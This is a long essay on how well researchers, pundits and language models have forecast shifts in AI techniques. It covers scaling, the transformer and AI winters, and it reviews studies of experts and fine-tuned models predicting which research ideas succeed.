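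Ilya Sutskever has one of the best records. He co-authored AlexNet in 2012 and the LSTM translation system of 2014, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3. All three successes followed from his belief that bigger networks trained on more data do better, so they weren't independent. That belief held up, but the field later replaced the LSTM. Hinton's record is similar. In 2006 he promoted a way of training networks one layer at a time that the field soon dropped, and his capsule networks of 2017 never caught on. Both men were much better at judging neural networks as a whole than at judging specific neural network techniques.

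Persistence doesn't separate the winners from the losers either. Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, in 1984 and worked on it until he died in 2023. He persisted as long as the neural network researchers did, and with as much conviction, but the field adopted neural networks instead.

People who wrote down a measurable expectation beforehand provide better evidence of skill. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which fitted curves to the error of small and medium-sized models and predicted that larger ones would continue to improve. GPT-3 followed a few months later, and its error stayed close to the curve as computing power increased another hundredfold. That result is unlikely to be luck, but the team was forecasting a trend within a technique it had already chosen.

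### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published the short essay *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019. He argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a problem, and by a large margin. His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers made quick gains by putting human knowledge into their programs but then lost to simpler programs running on faster machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and critics then dismissed it as a collection of "brute force methods", according to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

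Sutton knew how all these cases had ended when he chose them, so only later developments can test his rule. Gil and Selman posted a draft of their executive summary on the date given on Sutton's essay. They wanted to combine modules and build stores of knowledge, the sort of work he expected to lose. Over the next few years, large language models overtook this approach on most language tasks, which was a real success for his rule.

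Sutton's rule favors general methods that improve with more computing power, but it is little help in choosing among them. In 2017 the LSTM, Facebook's convolutional network and the transformer all fit that description. Someone who applied the rule would have rejected hand-written grammars, but to choose among the other three she would have needed to measure how each one improved with size. The rule also has no deadline, so a technique that is losing today can always win later.

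In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models are a good example of his lesson. He agreed that they use enormous computing power, but pointed out that they also absorb a huge amount of human knowledge from text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Many people who build language models consider them the lesson's greatest success. Both readings are reasonable, depending on whether text written by people counts as built-in knowledge or as data.

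### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued instead that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly. Engineers designed GPUs for video games, but the chips also happen to do these multiplications very fast. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores on 1,000 machines to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later a group at Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

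On this account, Minsky and Papert's doubts in 1988 were partly doubts about the computers of their day. The same account explains some of the Fifth Generation's failure, because the project's designers built specialised machines while mass production was making general-purpose ones cheaper. The transformer's timing was luckier, because by 2017 laboratories already had chips suited to its parallel calculations.

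A forecaster can narrow the candidates by checking which techniques suit the available hardware. In early 2017, this would have counted against the LSTM, which processes its input one step at a time. It would not have helped her choose between the transformer and the convolutional network, because both trained in parallel. Hooker's argument is also hard to test, since nobody knows how well the losing ideas would have done on chips designed for them. Companies now design their chips around the dominant technique, so a new one has to be much better to overcome that disadvantage.

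### Bets that are still open

LeCun is now betting against the technique that his own field produced. In 2025 he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, which works on world models. AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) quotes his definition of a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Li has founded a company, World Labs, on a related idea. They argue that text leaves out most of the information needed for physical action. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gives the example that picking up a coffee mug involves geometry, motion and touch. LeCun and Li have both been right before, but by the arithmetic above, that is only weak evidence that they are right again. The bet is also vague, because people use "world model" for robot control, video games and weather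 prediction.

Others want to replace or repair the transformer. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he would bet on an undiscovered architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Dubach's case rests on proofs that some of the transformer's weaknesses are structural, including one by Duman Keles and colleagues about how much computation attention needs on long texts. The history of *Perceptrons* is a reason for caution, because a proof can be correct while engineers find a way around the limit. By 2024, Google had a transformer that accepted texts of a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

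Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, formerly of Google, founded Core Automation to address a different weakness. They explain their reasoning in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A model's weights hardly change after its release, so it can use new information during a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends. If developers keep adjusting the weights instead, the model tends to forget things it knew before. Tworek wants an architecture that goes on learning while people use it. He used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, but he changed his mind after watching models improve on tests without becoming equally reliable in real work. Anil adds, much as Hooker does, that a design that is better in theory has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware.

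Transformers work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in words. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who heads another start-up, Pathway, considers this an inefficient addition to a design that handles time badly. In an interview for *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), she described models that reason with internal numbers instead of words. Pathway's BDH model has 150 million parameters, fewer than the larger of the two transformers that Google presented in 2017, so the evidence for it is about as informative as the evidence for the transformer was then.

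The 2026 AI100 panel, which includes Hooker, credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is running into limits on data and computing power, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Constantin reported that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

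Measurements from the laboratories only partly support this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes figures from the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss has kept falling with each generation of models, while reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills have improved. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had capability scores of 127 and 149 despite having about the same loss, and much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. So pretraining still improves models, and other kinds of training now add a lot to that improvement.

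*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which also sponsored the 2019 roadmap. Of those surveyed, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association's members know the field well, but so did the majority who preferred other methods to neural networks. The question also doesn't define "current AI approaches", and the 76 percent are making a much bolder claim if the term includes reinforcement learning on top of a language model.

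Few of these bets come with a test that both sides have agreed on. The table below proposes one for each.

| Bet | What would count as right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Robots trained mainly to predict scenes and actions beat those built on language models in unfamiliar places, and most investment follows | A language model with added video does as well |
| Learning after release | A model gets steadily better at a user's work over months, without retraining by its developer or loss of old skills | Longer memory or frequent retraining gives the same benefit |
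| Reasoning without words | A large version matches the best transformers on a broad range of tests at lower cost | The advantage stays confined to small models and puzzles |
| Scaling reaches its limits | Bigger training runs bring much smaller gains, and better algorithms supply most of the progress | Loss and capability keep improving with size as before |
| Current approaches will not produce AGI | Progress stalls short of an agreed definition until researchers adopt a clearly new method | An enlarged version of today's systems meets the definition |

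Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two machine learning researchers, have an open bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it. On a nearly identical question, nineteen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) put the chance at 98 percent. The price has stood at 64 percent on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market. One trader there gave up betting against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

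The word "like" could matter a great deal in such a bet. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention does most of the work of combining information from different words, and it includes linear attention, a cheaper variant that leaves out the softmax. In its simplest form, the output for word i is

Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ = qᵢSᵢ, where Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + kᵢᵀvᵢ

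with the sum running over all the words up to i. The left side is attention. The right side gives the same answer with a table, S, that stays the same size and changes a little after each word. That is a recurrent network. If such a model took the lead, Manifold's definition would count it as a win for the transformer, even though it can read a text one step at a time, as an LSTM does.

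## Forecasts that expected the old cycle to repeat

Some forecasters backed no particular technique. They expected the current AI technique to rise, disappoint and give way to another, because earlier ones had done so. This is the most direct way to predict the future from past paradigm shifts, and enough time has passed to check three such forecasts from the 2010s.

### The promises and the collapses

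The case for a cycle begins with the optimism of AI's founders. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of progress would begin in 1978, when machines would start designing better machines. By 1970, eight years after that guess, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, sixteen years later than his original date.

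Funding for AI research then fell. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Funding for neural networks shrank to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. In 1973 James Lighthill criticised the field in a report for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

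The second collapse followed the boom in expert systems, during which the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The term "AI Winter" comes from a 1984 panel discussion, held near the peak of the boom, where Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years and urged them to prevent such a winter. The panel gave no date, and its members wanted to avert a winter rather than predict one. Still, people who remembered the 1970s warned of a second collapse a few years before it happened, and this is probably the greatest success of reasoning from the cycle.

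### Does old hype count against new forecasts?

People often infer from this history that AI researchers always promise too much, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) tested that inference in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was trying to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up many of the famous predictions in their original context, and asked himself whether he would have believed them at the time.

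He concluded that the hype was real between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers exaggerate it. In the passage containing his sentence about "any work", Simon also wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. The most quoted prediction comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

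Not everyone shared the optimists' view. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent expected them to take more than 50.

In the boom of the 1980s, companies mostly wanted expert systems that did one job profitably, and few people were promising human-level machines. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power rather than the success of expert systems. So the field went through two booms and two collapses, but many experts predicted human-level AI too early in only one of the booms. This record is a weak reason to discount forecasts of human-level AI in general, though it may be a better reason to doubt what companies say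 about their products.

The collection is also narrow. Of its 65 forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gave this as a reason "not to draw any strong conclusions" from patterns in the data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a database of 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. They also reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts was wrong because of an error in how the two had built and read a spreadsheet, and they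 agreed with her. People still repeat the claim that experts predict AI no better than non-experts, but this study doesn't support it.

The other findings are more robust. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, notes that the predictions differ by a century or so, so many of them must be wrong. Apart from the very oldest, early predictions also look much like recent ones, which is weak evidence that forecasters learned little from events.

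A habit of predicting human-level AI in twenty years doesn't show whether a given forecast is too early or too late. Suppose someone makes that prediction every year from 1960 onwards and human-level AI arrives in 2040. The 2020 forecast is exactly right, every earlier one was too optimistic, and every later one is too pessimistic. If the forecasts contain little information, a careful reader should ignore them and look for other evidence. Adding ten or twenty years to each would assume that the optimism of the 1960s had persisted.

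Some people in the 1960s judged AI's prospects by what the programs of the day could do and why, without relying on a theory of cycles. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component does a simple, easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he added that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, and he was right about that too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed attack on the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that, at the time, he might have believed the hype after less than 15 hours of study but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40, though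 he admitted that he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

### Deep learning as one more wave

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), recalled a forecast he made in 2014 or 2015, when a professor asked him about the excitement over deep learning. He said it looked like all the previous waves. He predicted that people would make grand claims for a while, but the algorithms would prove finicky and unreliable, and another AI winter would follow. About ten years after the wave began, someone would show that the method was equivalent to some Bayesian model, a kind of statistical model that researchers already understood. Deep learning would then become one of the field's ordinary tools, and a new paradigm would eventually start the next wave.

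About five years after the transformer, Wentworth thought he had been basically right up to 2017. Networks before the transformer were finicky, and researchers did connect them to Bayesian models roughly on schedule. But the transformer arrived before the excitement died down, so there was no AI winter. The shift took about five years instead of the ten to fifteen he would have expected.

This is a memory with no dated document behind it, so it is weaker evidence than a written forecast. It is useful mainly because it separates the parts of the cycle. The replacement Wentworth expected did happen when the transformer displaced the recurrent networks of 2014, but the disappointment that was supposed to come first never did. A government or investor who held back in 2015 to wait for the winter would have missed the most productive years the field had yet had.

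Wentworth then considered the shorter cycle. If deep learning took off around 2012 and the transformer followed five years later, the next shift was due in about 2022. He called this a naive extrapolation from two data points and gave other reasons to expect a longer wait, but it still made him nervous. He said that if another year or two passed without a shift, he would expect the next one to take much longer. Reasoning models followed in 2024, but Wentworth was waiting for a change as large as the transformer.

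### Brooks and the "next big thing"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, left a much better record of his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He didn't know what it would be, but he wrote that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it.

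Brooks changed what he meant by "beyond deep learning" over the years. In 2018, a commenter called Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, comparing it to the heat engine, which outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that he didn't expect it to go away either. He meant that the hype would move on, and that graduate school applicants would soon mention something else more often.

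Four years later, Brooks (2022) set himself a stricter test in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. He wrote that all the candidates so far, including transformers, seemed to be derivatives of deep learning, and that if nothing else turned up he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. He thought there was something to large language models, but "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine".

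When Brooks (2024) scored the prediction again, he judged it correct, although its parts did less well when assessed separately. He argued that the next big thing was large language models, that the field had recognised it by March 2023, and that the key paper dated from 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also accepted that the prediction had come true. Brooks still listed it among the entries he had settled in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in August 2026.

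| Part of the forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing qualifies before 2023 | GPT-3 came out in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, but public excitement reached its height in 2023 |
| Something qualifies by 2027 | Large language models did, by general agreement |
| It goes beyond deep learning | Large language models are deep neural networks |
| Somebody has already published papers about it | Vaswani and colleagues had published the transformer paper in June 2017 |

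Brooks's date is impressive if public recognition counts as the event. Suppose that any five-year period has the same chance, p, of producing a next big thing. The chance that the first one arrives in 2023 to 2027, and not in 2018 to 2022, is p(1 − p), so a guess of the later period would be right at most 25 percent of the time, whatever p is. Brooks has said that he was lucky with the year.

The remark about published papers is less impressive, because almost any technique that becomes dominant within ten years will build on something already published. In this case the new technique had already appeared and translation researchers were adopting it, so Brooks had forecast how long the wider world would take to notice a change that had already begun. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes his method in much the same way. He says he was estimating how fast ideas,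 hype and deployment move, and "had no idea it would be LLMs".

Brooks got the date of the shift roughly right but badly underestimated what it would bring. In the same 2018 post, he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". Within three years, GPT-3 was taking on tasks that nobody had trained it for.

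In 2024, Brooks justified his dated forecast by saying that "it always happens that way." In the same scorecard he relied on the cycle again, warning that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon. Hale (2024) reported this under the headline *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts*, which was much firmer than anything Brooks had written. No AI winter has occurred in the almost three years since.

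### One technique per decade

The third forecast is from Hao (2019), *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Hao counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of a large public archive, up to November 2018. The counts showed three trends: words such as "logic" and "rule" gave way to words such as "data" and "network" by the early 2000s, neural networks overtook other learning methods after 2012, and mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly in the last few years of that period.

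Hao then placed these trends in a longer pattern in which one technique dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. The magazine first wrote under the headline of *We analyzed 16,625 papers* that the era of deep learning "is coming to an end", but later softened this to "may come to an end".

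The shift that Hao's article predicted didn't come, and in the 2020s researchers and companies built more on neural networks than ever. The article also never mentions the transformer, although the shift to transformers was already under way when it appeared, nineteen months after the transformer paper and three months after BERT.

The data also gave the decade pattern little support. The archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, so the first half of the list came from the conventional history of the field. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao herself describes "steady competition" among Bayesian networks, support vector machines, neural networks and other methods, which is hard to reconcile with one method dominating each decade. The word counts show two large changes in 25 years, from rules to machine learning and then to neural networks. The article made no forecast from the third trend, the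 rise of reinforcement learning, though it was a better clue to the 2020s than the six-decade pattern, since developers later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

Shannon warned in 1963 that people who extend past trends end up "predicting faster railroad trains and overlooking the possibility of airplanes". Anyone who took the decade pattern seriously in 2019 made the opposite mistake by expecting a new paradigm and overlooking how much the existing one would improve.

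### Why the rhythm broke

All three forecasts relied on very few cases. Before deep learning, AI had been through two booms that ended in a general winter, and perhaps three or four changes of dominant technique, depending on who is counting. A standard way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a chance of

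(s + 1) / (n + 2)

of happening next time. After two winters in two booms, the chance that a third boom ends in winter is 3/4. With four cases out of four it would be 5/6. Even at face value, then, the record left between a sixth and a quarter of the probability on the pattern failing, and nobody should have been very surprised when it did.

Brooks might answer that he has seen far more than four waves. His *What Will Transformers Transform?* lists about 25 that led people to expect human-level AI too soon, among them expert systems, fuzzy logic, support vector machines, IBM's Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The list is decent evidence that people get overexcited, but it gives no interval between paradigm shifts, because few of the entries ever dominated the field or brought on a winter, and several are the same technique reappearing. Brooks acknowledged that, although he had been right to discount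 every earlier wave, he might be "just pattern matching" in the latest case.

The conditions behind the early collapses had also changed, and a forecaster in 2015 could have known it. In the 1970s a few government bodies paid for most of the research, so a single critical report could shut down most of a country's programme. By the late 2010s Google's search engine, Facebook's news feed and Netflix's recommendations used deep learning, and these companies had their own reasons to pay for more research. Commercial use doesn't guarantee continued investment, since expert systems were saving companies money shortly before their market collapsed. But unlike expert systems, which had gained little from faster computers, neural networks improved with more data and computing power.

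Far more computing power was also available. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine. The field had also grown since the 1972 survey, which covered 67 people. A larger field can work on many possible successors to a technique while that technique is still improving. This may be why the transformer arrived before the expected disappointment, though one case isn't enough to test that.

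Comparisons with the past can mislead even when their facts are correct. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Minsky and his fellow researcher Roger Schank saw expert systems as mostly twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and thought real advances would need new ideas. They were right to be unimpressed by expert systems. Thirty years later the same description fitted deep learning almost perfectly, because backpropagation was an old idea that cheap GPUs had made practical, but anyone who drew the same conclusion about deep learning was wrong.

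### What the failure leaves standing

A forecasting rule that is right three times in four will sometimes fail, so dropping it after one failure would be as hasty as trusting it after two successes. Parts of the old pattern also held. A new technique replaced the leading one of 2014, it came from work that researchers had already published, and several years passed between the paper and the public excitement. Someone who expects a new technique to dominate by the early 2030s can reasonably assume that a paper about it already exists, but this is of limited help because there are also papers about hundreds of techniques that will not dominate.

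This failure gives most reason to doubt patterns that have few cases and no stated cause. The curve that predicted GPT-3's error also extrapolated from the past, but it was fitted to many measurements of one quantity. Anyone making a more formal estimate of when the next shift will arrive has only the same few cases that Brooks and Wentworth used, but can at least state how uncertain the estimate is.

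Brooks no longer seems to expect a new technique every decade. He now describes everything from the first mathematical neurons of 1943 to today's language models as one long development, with the basic unit in place by 1960. He predicts that in the ten years to 2036, academics will try neural systems well beyond that unit, and that several candidates will emerge but no clear winner.

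## Can experts pick the winning idea in advance?

If Brooks is right about the next ten years, researchers will soon have several candidate ideas to choose from and no obvious winner. Famous past bets are a poor guide to how well they will choose, because people remember the striking ones and nobody counted the rest. A few groups have run controlled studies in which they ask many people or programs to judge the same ideas and count how often the judgments are right.

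### Two ideas, one winner

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of predicting which of two research ideas did better on a set of benchmarks. Each question gives a research goal and describes two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to break its own rules). They took ideas and scores from conference papers, dropped any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, and counted an idea as the winner if it did better on most of the benchmarks. This gave them 1,585 pairs for testing, each with at least one idea that came out after 1 June 2024, and 6,000 pairs for training.

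The human test used 45 pairs of ideas from five popular topics in language processing and 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68 percent of them had published on the topic they judged. Each spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote of the five experts picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experts often chose the more mathematical idea even when it was the weaker one.

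With only 45 pairs, a panel whose true accuracy was 60 percent would do this badly about one time in twelve, so the experts may have had some skill. But a panel whose true accuracy was 75 percent would almost never do this badly.

Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each of the five topics, and together these experts got 60 percent right. They treat this as a ceiling on human performance, but it isn't evidence that a few experts have real skill, because picking the best of five after seeing the results favours whoever was lucky. If five people guessed by tossing coins on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 69 percent right.

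### A model trained on past results

A language model did better than the experts on the same test. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, by training it further on the 6,000 older pairs and their outcomes. They also gave it a search program that looked for related papers from before June 2024, summarised them in full and discarded the irrelevant ones. The system got 64.4 percent of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77 percent of all 1,585.

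The system got 29 pairs right, seven more than the experts, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 right about 4 percent of the time. The system's score on the full set is much stronger evidence. That score also suggests that the 45 pairs were unusually hard, so the experts, who judged only those pairs, might have done better on the others.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52 percent, and Wen and colleagues describe such models as no better than chance. That may understate their ability, because an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the winner both times it saw a pair, once in each order. A model that made a fresh random guess each time would get 25 percent under this rule. Fine-tuning still raised accuracy substantially, but only when the model was trained to give the answer directly. When it was trained to write out its reasoning first, accuracy was 48 percent.

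Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, usually a new method and an older one that the researchers compared it with. Researchers tend to publish methods that worked, so a model might score well just by identifying the paper's own idea. Wen and colleagues tested this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to pick them.

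The cleanest test used unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, language researchers had carried out 35 new ideas, some from people and some from AI, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Excluding ties, the prediction system got 21 of 33 outcomes right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Smaller models and public leaderboards

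Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (May 2026) ran a larger study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They fine-tuned a model with only 8 billion parameters, and it picked the winner 77.1 percent of the time. GPT-5, a far more capable model without this training, picked it 61.1 percent of the time. They also showed each pair in both orders, so chance was again 25 percent.

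The small model's accuracy rose with the gap between the two ideas' scores, from 71 percent when they differed by about one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores on a leaderboard are) to about 85 percent when they differed by two or three.

Another version of the model got 67.5 percent on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. But on pairs from leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, with papers from 2024 or later, no version did better than 49.1 percent, and GPT-5 got 46 percent. These pairs were newer, came from unfamiliar fields and included near ties, any of which could explain the drop.

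The main result is limited as evidence about forecasting because Mule and colleagues put ideas from the same years into both the training and test sets. A model could therefore learn which kinds of method were winning in a given year and use that to judge other ideas from that year, whereas a real forecaster has no future results to learn from. One version of the model came to regularly justify its choices on the grounds that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

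### When the answer key is another expert

Experts do better than language models at picking the research proposals that an experienced researcher prefers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a language model. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and the right answer for each pair is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The paper estimates that other researchers agree with these answers 77 percent of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance, which is 50 percent. Fable 5 did better the longer it reasoned, rising from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest.

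Nobody carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* can't show whether the researchers' preferences were correct. The 77 percent figure also depends heavily on which pairs the benchmark includes. When researchers first rated the proposals on their own, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only cases in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Of the disagreements discussed, 23 percent were about facts nobody yet knew, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 17 percent, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

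Experts in the 2025 study sided with the majority of their group 75.1 percent of the time, but the majority was right less than half the time. The 75.1 percent figure also overstates how much they agreed, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing by coin toss would side with their majority 69 percent of the time.

### Two committees for the same papers

Conference reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because they judge finished papers that include results. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS), which later accepted the transformer paper, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. If they had picked the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64.

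Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them (Wen and colleagues quote 24 percent), and about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with different reviewers. Reviewers were about as consistent as they had been seven years earlier, although the field had grown enormously.

These experiments measure only agreement, so Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first one, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between review scores and citations. Among rejected papers they could trace to publication elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Selection may partly explain the lack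 of correlation among accepted papers, since their scores were all fairly high and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit because they reflect how much attention a paper gets.

Still, attention from other researchers is close to what a paradigm shift requires, and reviewers couldn't predict it even when they could see the results. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure language models' research judgement, found that they were also "quite bad" at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, though it suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good taste. The favourable reviews of the transformer paper are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that experts can pick the winning idea, because the same process also favoured many papers that later had little influence.

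### From ordinary papers to paradigm shifts

All of these studies are about ordinary papers, most of which differ from their rivals by small amounts, so their results, including the 48.9 percent, probably understate how well experts recognise a big advantage once there is evidence for it. The small model's accuracy rose from 71 to about 85 percent as the gap between ideas widened, and human accuracy probably rises too, though nobody has tested that. In 2017, people who built translation systems noticed the transformer's advantage at once.

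For picking a field-changing idea before the evidence arrives, these tests are far too easy. They offer two candidates, while a forecaster has to choose from everything the field publishes. Let a be the chance that a judge ranks the future winner above a randomly chosen rival, and let N be the number of papers. The number of papers that the judge will, on average, rank above the winner is

(1 − a)(N − 1)

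A judge with 77 percent accuracy would rank about 2,300 of 10,000 papers ahead of the right one. With 99 percent accuracy, the judge would still rank about 100 ahead of it, and getting it into the top ten would take 99.9 percent.

The tests also hold the size of the experiment fixed. In 2018 Google's improved LSTM system narrowly beat the big transformer at translating English into German. A judge with perfect skill at this kind of test would therefore have picked the LSTM. The transformer became dominant because of its performance at far larger sizes, which no benchmark of the time measured. A paradigm shift can also change which benchmarks people care about, as it did when sentiment classification lost its importance.

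If anything, these results overstate how well experts can forecast which techniques will succeed. Experts who can't reliably choose between two ideas on a known benchmark, with results due in months, are very unlikely to choose correctly among thousands when the benchmark doesn't exist yet and the results may take years.

### Could better AI predictors change this?

A machine predictor needs current knowledge of the field. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45 to 53.7 percent. They suspect that it lacked both reasoning ability and recent knowledge. If recent knowledge is a large part of the skill, a predictor will be least reliable just after a paradigm shift, when much of its knowledge is out of date. A predictor also learns from a literature that concentrates on a few popular topics,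 so it has few examples of the unusual ideas that could start a shift.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Hinton and Sutskever were similarly right about neural networks but often wrong about which kind. However, the study compares the proposals with what researchers published, and the fashionable approach isn't always the one that wins.

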